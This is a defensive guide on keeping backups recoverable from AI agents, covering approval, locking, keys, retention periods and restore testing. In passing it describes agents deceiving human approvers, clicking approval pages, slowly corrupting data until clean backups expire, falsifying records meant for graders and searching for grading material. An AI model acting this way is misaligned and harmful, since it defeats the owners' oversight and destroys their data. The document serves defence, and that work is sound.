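All three approvers should have to agree to a deletion, since deletion is seldom urgent and a missing approver would only delay it. Requiring two approvers would be better for access during a recovery. The percentages are invented, and real approvers are unlikely to judge independently if all three read the same persuasive explanation.

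### Persuading an approver or using their computer

An agent trying to get a backup deleted could write that explanation, saying, for example, that the backups are duplicates or that the storage bill is about to exceed the budget. The agent could also be mistaken, as the PocketOS agent apparently was about its staging volume. Approvers who are used to agreeing with an agent's requests are a weak check on both deception and error, and the coding-agent vendor's 93% figure suggests that agreement easily becomes a habit.

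People already get past such checks by talking. Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones someone and pretends to be a colleague or another trusted person, started 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher describes groups that deceive IT help desks to bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code. In Sophos's survey, 97% of victims whose attackers got in with stolen credentials had some form of multi-factor authentication. Many of them may have left it off on the system that the attacker used, so the figure doesn't show that it is useless.

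If an approver has left the approval page open, an agent on the same computer could perhaps click the button itself, without persuading anyone. The provider would then record a valid decision by a trusted person. AWS News Feed's *AWS Backup launches Multi-party approval support for logically air-gapped vaults* (2025) lists a later change, from May 2026, that adds a one-time code to the approval process. The code helps if it arrives on a separate device, but much less if it arrives in an inbox the agent can read.

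Approvers should therefore use devices that no agent runs on. Before approving a deletion, they can speak to the person who supposedly wants it and look up the backup themselves, instead of relying on the description in the request.

### A disk in a cupboard, or another company

An agent can't erase a backup on an unplugged disk, even if it has every password in the company. *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* reports that the NCSC stressed offline backups after several ransomware victims found that all their backups had been online during the attack and that the criminals had encrypted them along with everything else.

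Offline copies are exposed while somebody updates them. A company with one disk has no offline copy during that time, but a company with two can alternate them and always keep one disconnected. Alternating disks also gives some protection against an agent that waits for a disk to appear. It doesn't protect against an agent that corrupts the live data so slowly that the company copies the corrupted data onto both disks.

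People have to make offline copies, and they forget or put it off. The newest copy may be a week or a month old, and someone may have to drive to another building to get it. An agent could also influence these people, for example by reporting that a disk is faulty and needs erasing. The owner should have someone check such a report on a computer that the agent doesn't control.

A copy with a second provider is easier to keep current. The second provider has its own accounts and deletion rules, so the copy also protects against the first provider's mistakes and the closure of the customer's account there. If another company had been fetching a copy of the PocketOS database every night, Crane could have restored Saturday's bookings from data less than a day old without waiting for Railway.

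A pulled copy avoids the hypothetical company's mistake of leaving a password for the second provider where the agent could find it. The owner can also ask the second provider for a compliance lock, which would limit the harm if an agent found a login anyway.

### Keys that open the copies

Any of these copies that is encrypted cannot be read without its key. A compliance lock prevents the encrypted file from being deleted, but it does not protect a key held in another service.

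Cloud providers usually delay the destruction of keys. In AWS's key management service, the person requesting the deletion chooses a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, and the default is 30. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault keeps a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, depending on the vault's settings. An administrator can erase the key sooner unless the vault's owner has switched on a further protection.

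These periods can be much shorter than the lock on the backup. For an adversary who can delete the key and close the account as well as wait for the lock to expire, the owner has at most

min(*L*, *K*, *A*)

days to respond, where *L* is the time left on the lock, *K* is the waiting period for the key and *A* is the period in which the owner can reopen the account. With a lock of 365 days, a key wait of 7 days and an account period of 90 days, the owner has only a week. If the adversary can't touch the key, the limit rises to 90 days, and if it can't close the account either, the lock gives its full year.

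The simplest remedy is to put the encryption key outside the agent's reach too. By default, a logically air-gapped vault uses a key that AWS owns, so the customer cannot delete it. If the customer supplies a key instead, AWS advises keeping it in a different account. Using the AWS-owned key requires more trust in AWS, while supplying a key gives the customer one more account to protect.

NCSC guidance also recommends keeping a paper copy of the master key, as text or a QR code, in a safe place. An agent can't delete this copy, but anyone who finds both it and the encrypted backup can read the data. The customer can make the copy only if the key service lets them export the key. The owner should also keep a way to prove the company's identity to the provider by phone, since an agent might have removed every normal login.

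### Untested against a capable agent

Neither the documentation for these designs nor the ransomware evidence includes a test in which a capable AI agent tries to destroy a company's locked, separate or offline backups. The documentation describes how the designs should behave, and the ransomware evidence concerns human attackers. AWS cites assessments of its two locking features by the consultancy Cohasset Associates, but these concern American rules on financial record-keeping. Kutscher writes that Mandiant's testers now use prompt injection in their simulated attacks on clients, but gives no results for backups.

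Chen and colleagues ran the closest experiment on a single Linux computer. Its results support the general idea of keeping backups separate, but it did not include a cloud account, compliance lock or human approver.

A fuller test would put an agent in a realistic simulated company with disposable data and tell it to prevent recovery. Researchers would first give it ordinary permissions, then repeat the test with an administrator's role and with control of an approver's laptop. They would score each run by trying to restore the data.

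Some designs will probably protect backups better than others. A compliance lock depends on a fairly simple rule in the provider's software, so being more persuasive doesn't help an agent get past it. Approvers can be persuaded, and a second account adds little protection if an agent can get its passwords. Isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face attack, so owners should be most doubtful about designs that need many settings to be right at once.

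### What locking costs

Storage is the most predictable cost. A company that keeps a full 500-gigabyte copy every night under a 30-day lock is always paying for about 15 terabytes. With a one-year lock, that rises to more than 180 terabytes. Storing only the changes since the previous night would reduce the total considerably, but the company still couldn't save money by deleting backups before their locks expire.

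Mistakes in a lock's settings are expensive for the same reason. AWS warns that a backup with its retention set to "Always" will stay in a compliance-locked vault forever once the grace period ends. An agent that configures backups could choose that setting by accident. In S3, any user with permission to set a retention period can also extend it, and in compliance mode nobody can then shorten it. The owner can prevent the worst errors by setting a maximum retention period and, as AWS suggests, trying the settings in governance mode first.

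Separation also slows people down. An administrator who could once restore a database alone may have to find two approvers or wait for a colleague with access to the other account. Staff who find this tiresome may save a password somewhere convenient, which undoes the separation. Restoring from ordinary snapshots after everyday mistakes avoids much of the annoyance.

Locked backups are hardest to reconcile with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a customer's data from its live database within minutes, but it can't delete that data from a backup under a compliance lock. A short retention period limits how long the data stays in the backup, but the period must be longer than the detection delay. The company can also keep a list of the records it has erased, preferably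 as reference numbers instead of names, and erase them again after any restoration. This list needs a backup too, because without it the company wouldn't know which restored records to erase.

Some companies encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the person asks for erasure. The locked backups stay unchanged, but nobody can read that person's data in them. This method deliberately allows keys to be destroyed, which key protection is supposed to prevent, so an agent that handles erasure requests could destroy every customer's key by mistake or on an outsider's orders. A waiting period before each key is deleted would give people time to notice, and so would a daily limit on how many keys the agent can delete, as long as the key service enforces the limit and the agent can't change it.

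## Finding a clean copy and restoring it

A locked backup preserves the data as it was when the system made the copy, including any errors. An agent can therefore prevent recovery without deleting anything. If it changes records and nobody notices, the backup system copies the damage every night and the clean copies expire on schedule.

### Damage that nobody notices

People usually notice an accidental deletion quickly, because something stops working. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and the agent that emptied a Windows developer's project reported the damage itself.

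AI agents can corrupt a document's content by accident, and the damage can go unnoticed for weeks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes tests of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from programming to music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, leading models at the time, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long job. The errors were few but severe, and they accumulated without warning. Newer models may do better.

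An adversary has a reason to cause this kind of damage, because every day of delay brings the clean backups closer to expiry. Security researchers have used the term "storage jamming" for deliberately planting false data. *Practical Defenses Against Storage Jamming* explains that false values spread whenever an authorised user or program reads them, and that the changes can be too small for practical audits to detect.

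Staying hidden limits the damage, though. In tests of a ransomware detector for Linux, *GuardFS* (2024) reports delays of between 4 and 44 seconds before detection. A strain called roar evaded detection better than the others by pausing between bursts of activity, but the pauses reduced the number of files it could encrypt. An agent that alters a few records a day over several weeks faces a similar trade-off.

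### How long to keep backups

Whether a clean copy survives depends on four lengths of time:

- *I*, the backup interval, is the time between one backup and the next.
- *D*, the detection delay, runs from the first harmful change to its discovery.
- *T*, the restoration time, runs from the discovery until the restoration is complete.
- *R*, the retention period, is how long the company keeps each backup.

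In the worst case, the system made its last clean backup almost a full interval before the first harmful change. That copy is nearly *I* + *D* old when somebody discovers the damage, and it has to last for a further *T*. The company is therefore certain to have a clean copy if

*R* ≥ *I* + *D* + *T*.

Suppose a company makes a backup every night, takes 20 days to discover the damage and needs one day to restore its data. It must keep backups for at least 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 days. The table counts days from the first harmful change and assumes the worst case:

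| | 7-day retention | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Last clean copy expires | Day 6 | Day 29 |
| Copies left on day 20 | 7, all damaged | 30, of which 9 are clean |
| Longest detection delay covered | 5 days | 28 days |

If the company keeps backups for seven days, it loses its last clean copy two weeks before anyone looks for it. Keeping them for 30 days preserves that copy until eight days after the restoration ends.

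The formula assumes that every backup succeeds. If ten nightly backups in a row failed before the damage began, *I* is 11 days instead of one.

Even when recovery succeeds, restoring everything to the last clean copy may discard up to *D* + *I* of legitimate work (21 days in this example), along with anything people enter during the restoration. Longer retention doesn't reduce that loss.

A company can cheaply prepare for damage that goes unnoticed for a long time by keeping some backups longer than others. If it keeps daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for a year, it stores about 42 copies instead of 365. For damage that goes unnoticed for 100 days, the monthly copies satisfy the formula, since 31 + 100 + 1 is less than 365. But the company could lose up to 131 days of work if it restored everything from a monthly copy.

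No retention period is long enough if *D* has no limit. An adversary who can read the backup settings knows how long to wait. The owner therefore also needs a way to find quiet damage within a known time.

### Keeping every version

In *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed a storage device that keeps earlier versions of changed or deleted data for a guaranteed period, whatever commands the computer sends. They call this period the detection window, because an owner who discovers an intrusion within it can still recover every earlier version.

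Saving a version at every change reduces *I* almost to zero, so the window only has to cover *D* + *T*. The owner can also restore a file to its state just before the first harmful change. With snapshots, the owner can recover a legitimate change only if a snapshot was taken after that change and before the damage.

The length of the window is roughly the space set aside for old versions divided by the amount of data written each day. Strunk and colleagues projected how long 10 gigabytes, a fifth of a large disk at the time, would last at the rates found in three earlier studies:

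| Setting of the earlier study | Data written per day | Projected window |
|---|---|---|
| One file system used by a dozen researchers | 110 MB | Over 90 days |
| File servers spread across a wide network | 143 MB per server | Over 70 days |
| Windows computers, including scientific and development work | 1 GB per server | 10 days |

The researchers estimated that storing only compressed differences between versions would extend the time for which every version can be kept to between 50 and 470 days. They based this estimate on a week of their own program code, and other data may shrink less. Dividing storage space by the amount written each day still gives the number of days before any compression, so a company that writes 50 gigabytes a day needs 1.5 terabytes to keep every version for 30 days.

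The S4 prototype ran about as fast as ordinary file servers. The unavoidable slowdown from the protection was estimated at less than 13%, although the untuned process that deletes expired versions could halve the speed at worst.

An intruder can try to fill the space a storage device keeps for old versions. If the device discards the oldest versions, it loses the clean data first. If it stops saving versions, the owner can no longer trace what the intruder did, and if it refuses new data, everyone's work stops. Strunk and colleagues chose to slow down the machine that appeared to be responsible, which gives a person time to intervene, but said they did not know how well this would work in practice.

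The device's administrator can still shorten the window or erase old versions. Strunk and colleagues suggested protecting these powers with a physical switch or a well-guarded key. *TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (2019) warns that an intruder who took over the administrator account of S4 or any similar system could destroy large amounts of data at once.

### Choosing the recovery point

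The recovery point is the earlier state the owner decides to restore. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), which examines ransomware recovery in manufacturing, warns against assuming that the newest backup is clean. It recommends choosing a copy based on evidence that it is clean and that its systems are still consistent with each other. For example, a database restored to Tuesday may refer to documents missing from a file store restored to Sunday.

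An owner with a reliable test for the damage can find the newest clean copy without opening every one. With 30 nightly copies, the owner can test one in the middle, rule out half of them and repeat, which takes at most five tests. This works only if the damage stays in every later copy once it appears. An agent that alters different records on different days may leave a copy in which the prices are still right but the addresses are already wrong.

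If no such test exists, the owner can look for the earliest moment the agent could have caused harm, such as when it first gained write access or read a planted instruction. A copy from before that moment is the safest choice, but restoring it may lose a lot of good work.

A copy with correct data can still contain the cause of the damage. Restoring a compromised login system may let an intruder back in. Ding and colleagues point out that a false memory planted in an agent can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, so a snapshot of the agent taken before the first visible harm may already contain it. The owner should remove the cause before reconnecting the restored system.

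### Other people's work and effects outside the system

While the damage goes unnoticed, people keep working, often on the same records. Strunk and colleagues observe that the more effort people have put into their changes, the more they want to keep them. They also observe that tampering is easier to miss in large and complex data.

Suppose an agent has altered 200 of a shop's 50,000 prices. The owner can load a clean copy beside the live database and restore only the altered prices that nobody has edited since. A person has to decide what to do with any that someone has edited. This takes longer than replacing the whole database, but it preserves other work done since the copy was made. Merging likewise preserved a colleague's later paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

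The owner must also correct any data that depended on the false values. An invoice based on a wrong price is wrong even if the agent never touched the invoice. Strunk and colleagues suggest using the storage device's log to find these dependencies, for instance where a program read one file just before writing another, but they acknowledge that this can only produce an estimate.

A temporary recovery can leave new data to reconcile later. Anything PocketOS's staff entered while using the three-month-old copy presumably had to be merged with the data Railway later restored.

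Restoring a copy doesn't reverse effects outside the system, and it can erase the company's own record of them. Ding and colleagues argue that commitments such as purchases must remain traceable to the internal record that authorised them. If an agent ordered stock last week and the company restores a copy from last month, the supplier will still deliver the goods, but the company's database will have no record of the order. Before restoring, the company should save a list of everything the system has sent, bought or promised since the copy was made.

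Restoring a backup also restores old permissions. A login the company cancelled after the recovery point may work again, and so may the token the agent used to cause the damage.

### Why the agent should not repair its own damage

An agent that has just damaged a system may offer to fix it, and it often has the most information about what it did. But a hostile agent could use the repair to complete the damage, and a hijacked one still has the planted text in its session. Even a well-meaning agent may still be acting on the mistake that led to the damage. If it has confused production with staging, it could restore test data over the customers' records. Any agent doing the repair would also need access to the backups just when the owner has most reason to revoke it.

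*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured how often agents repeat completed actions after their code fails partway through. It used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other applications that agents operate by writing code. When a block of code fails after completing some of its actions, the agent sees the error, rewrites the code and runs it again, although those actions have already taken effect. An initial search found 1,897 failed blocks that seemed to fit this description, and in 70.6% of them the agent issued the completed actions again.

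The researchers then sampled 200 cases from ten models and compared the applications' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. The databases confirmed a partly completed block in 145 cases, and the researchers could judge the outcome in 143. The agent's recovery was harmful in 30:

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action | 20 | Adding the same item again |
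| Destroyed existing data | 4 | Emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run |
| Made a wrong change for the first time | 6 | Ordering a product the task didn't call for |

The agent had not repaired the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases. Trofimov and Novikov sampled equally from older and newer models, although older models produced most of the failures. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries are harmful, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

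This rate is weak evidence about current agents, since only nine of the 200 cases came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping, and one small open model supplied more than half of them. The agents were also finishing a task, not restoring a backup, and some of the wrong changes may have been ordinary planning errors. The study still gives a reason to check a repair by looking at the data, because a simple monitor for repeated actions caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm.

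An agent can also destroy the data a repair depends on. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 maintenance tasks, with three attempts at each. One task was to recover a damaged SQLite database. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, before merging them into the main database. Opening the database can start this merge, which in this task could remove the pages needed for the repair.

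Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. The other five appear to be the ones that averaged a perfect score on the task, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Some other scores on this task are less reliable because several agents searched for the grading material.

An engineer could easily open the database first too, since looking inside is a natural way to start. The precaution for both people and agents is to make a complete copy of the damaged system, store it where the repair can't change it, and investigate a second copy. The untouched copy also lets the owner start again after choosing the wrong recovery point.

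A different agent with read-only access to the copies could still help by comparing versions and listing suspicious changes for a person to approve or reject. But if it runs the same model as the first agent, it may make the same mistake, so its agreement is weak evidence that the repair is right.

### What a restore test should check

A restore test is a practice run in which someone rebuilds a system from its backups. Counting the backups doesn't show whether they can be restored. After the script emptied the Windows developer's project, Git could still list thousands of file names, but Fadilpašić reports that it could no longer recover their contents.

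In their recovery experiments, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the backup was available, whether the restored files matched it exactly, whether the system passed a separate health check, how much later work was lost, and how long the restoration took. The restoration time gives the owner a real value for *T*, as long as it includes the time spent finding the people and keys.

An exact match shows that the data was copied accurately, not that it was correct in the first place, so the tester should also compare some of the contents with records kept elsewhere, such as bank statements or signed contracts. The test should include a copy close to expiry as well as last night's, because the company would need the older copy if damage went unnoticed for a long time.

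The tester should then restart the restored system. In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether a repair worked and 80.9% of checks on whether it lasted, for instance through a restart. They passed 38.9% of checks for leftover problems, such as outdated settings, though these checks came from only two tasks. Some agents repaired the fault they were given but cut off a neighbouring machine, so the tester should also check connected systems.

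Regular tests can also limit the detection delay, *D*. If a test reliably reveals the damage, *D* can't be much longer than the time between tests. A company with nightly backups, a one-day restoration and tests every 30 days needs to keep backups for at least 32 days, so 30-day retention is slightly too short. Testing every two weeks would reduce the requirement to 16 days. This limit doesn't apply to changes too small for the test to find.

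The test needs an account that can read the backups and their keys, so the agent should not be able to use that account. An agent with that access could steal the data, learn where every copy is, or alter the results so that a failed backup appeared to work. Agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify records that they expected a grader to read. The results should therefore go to people through a channel the agent can't change.

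A separate account also makes the test more realistic. If the tester logs in through the company's main account, a successful restoration doesn't show that the company could recover after losing that account. The tester should start with only what would survive, such as the second account, the paper key and the provider's telephone number. The restored system should have no connection to outside systems, or it may resend old emails and payments.
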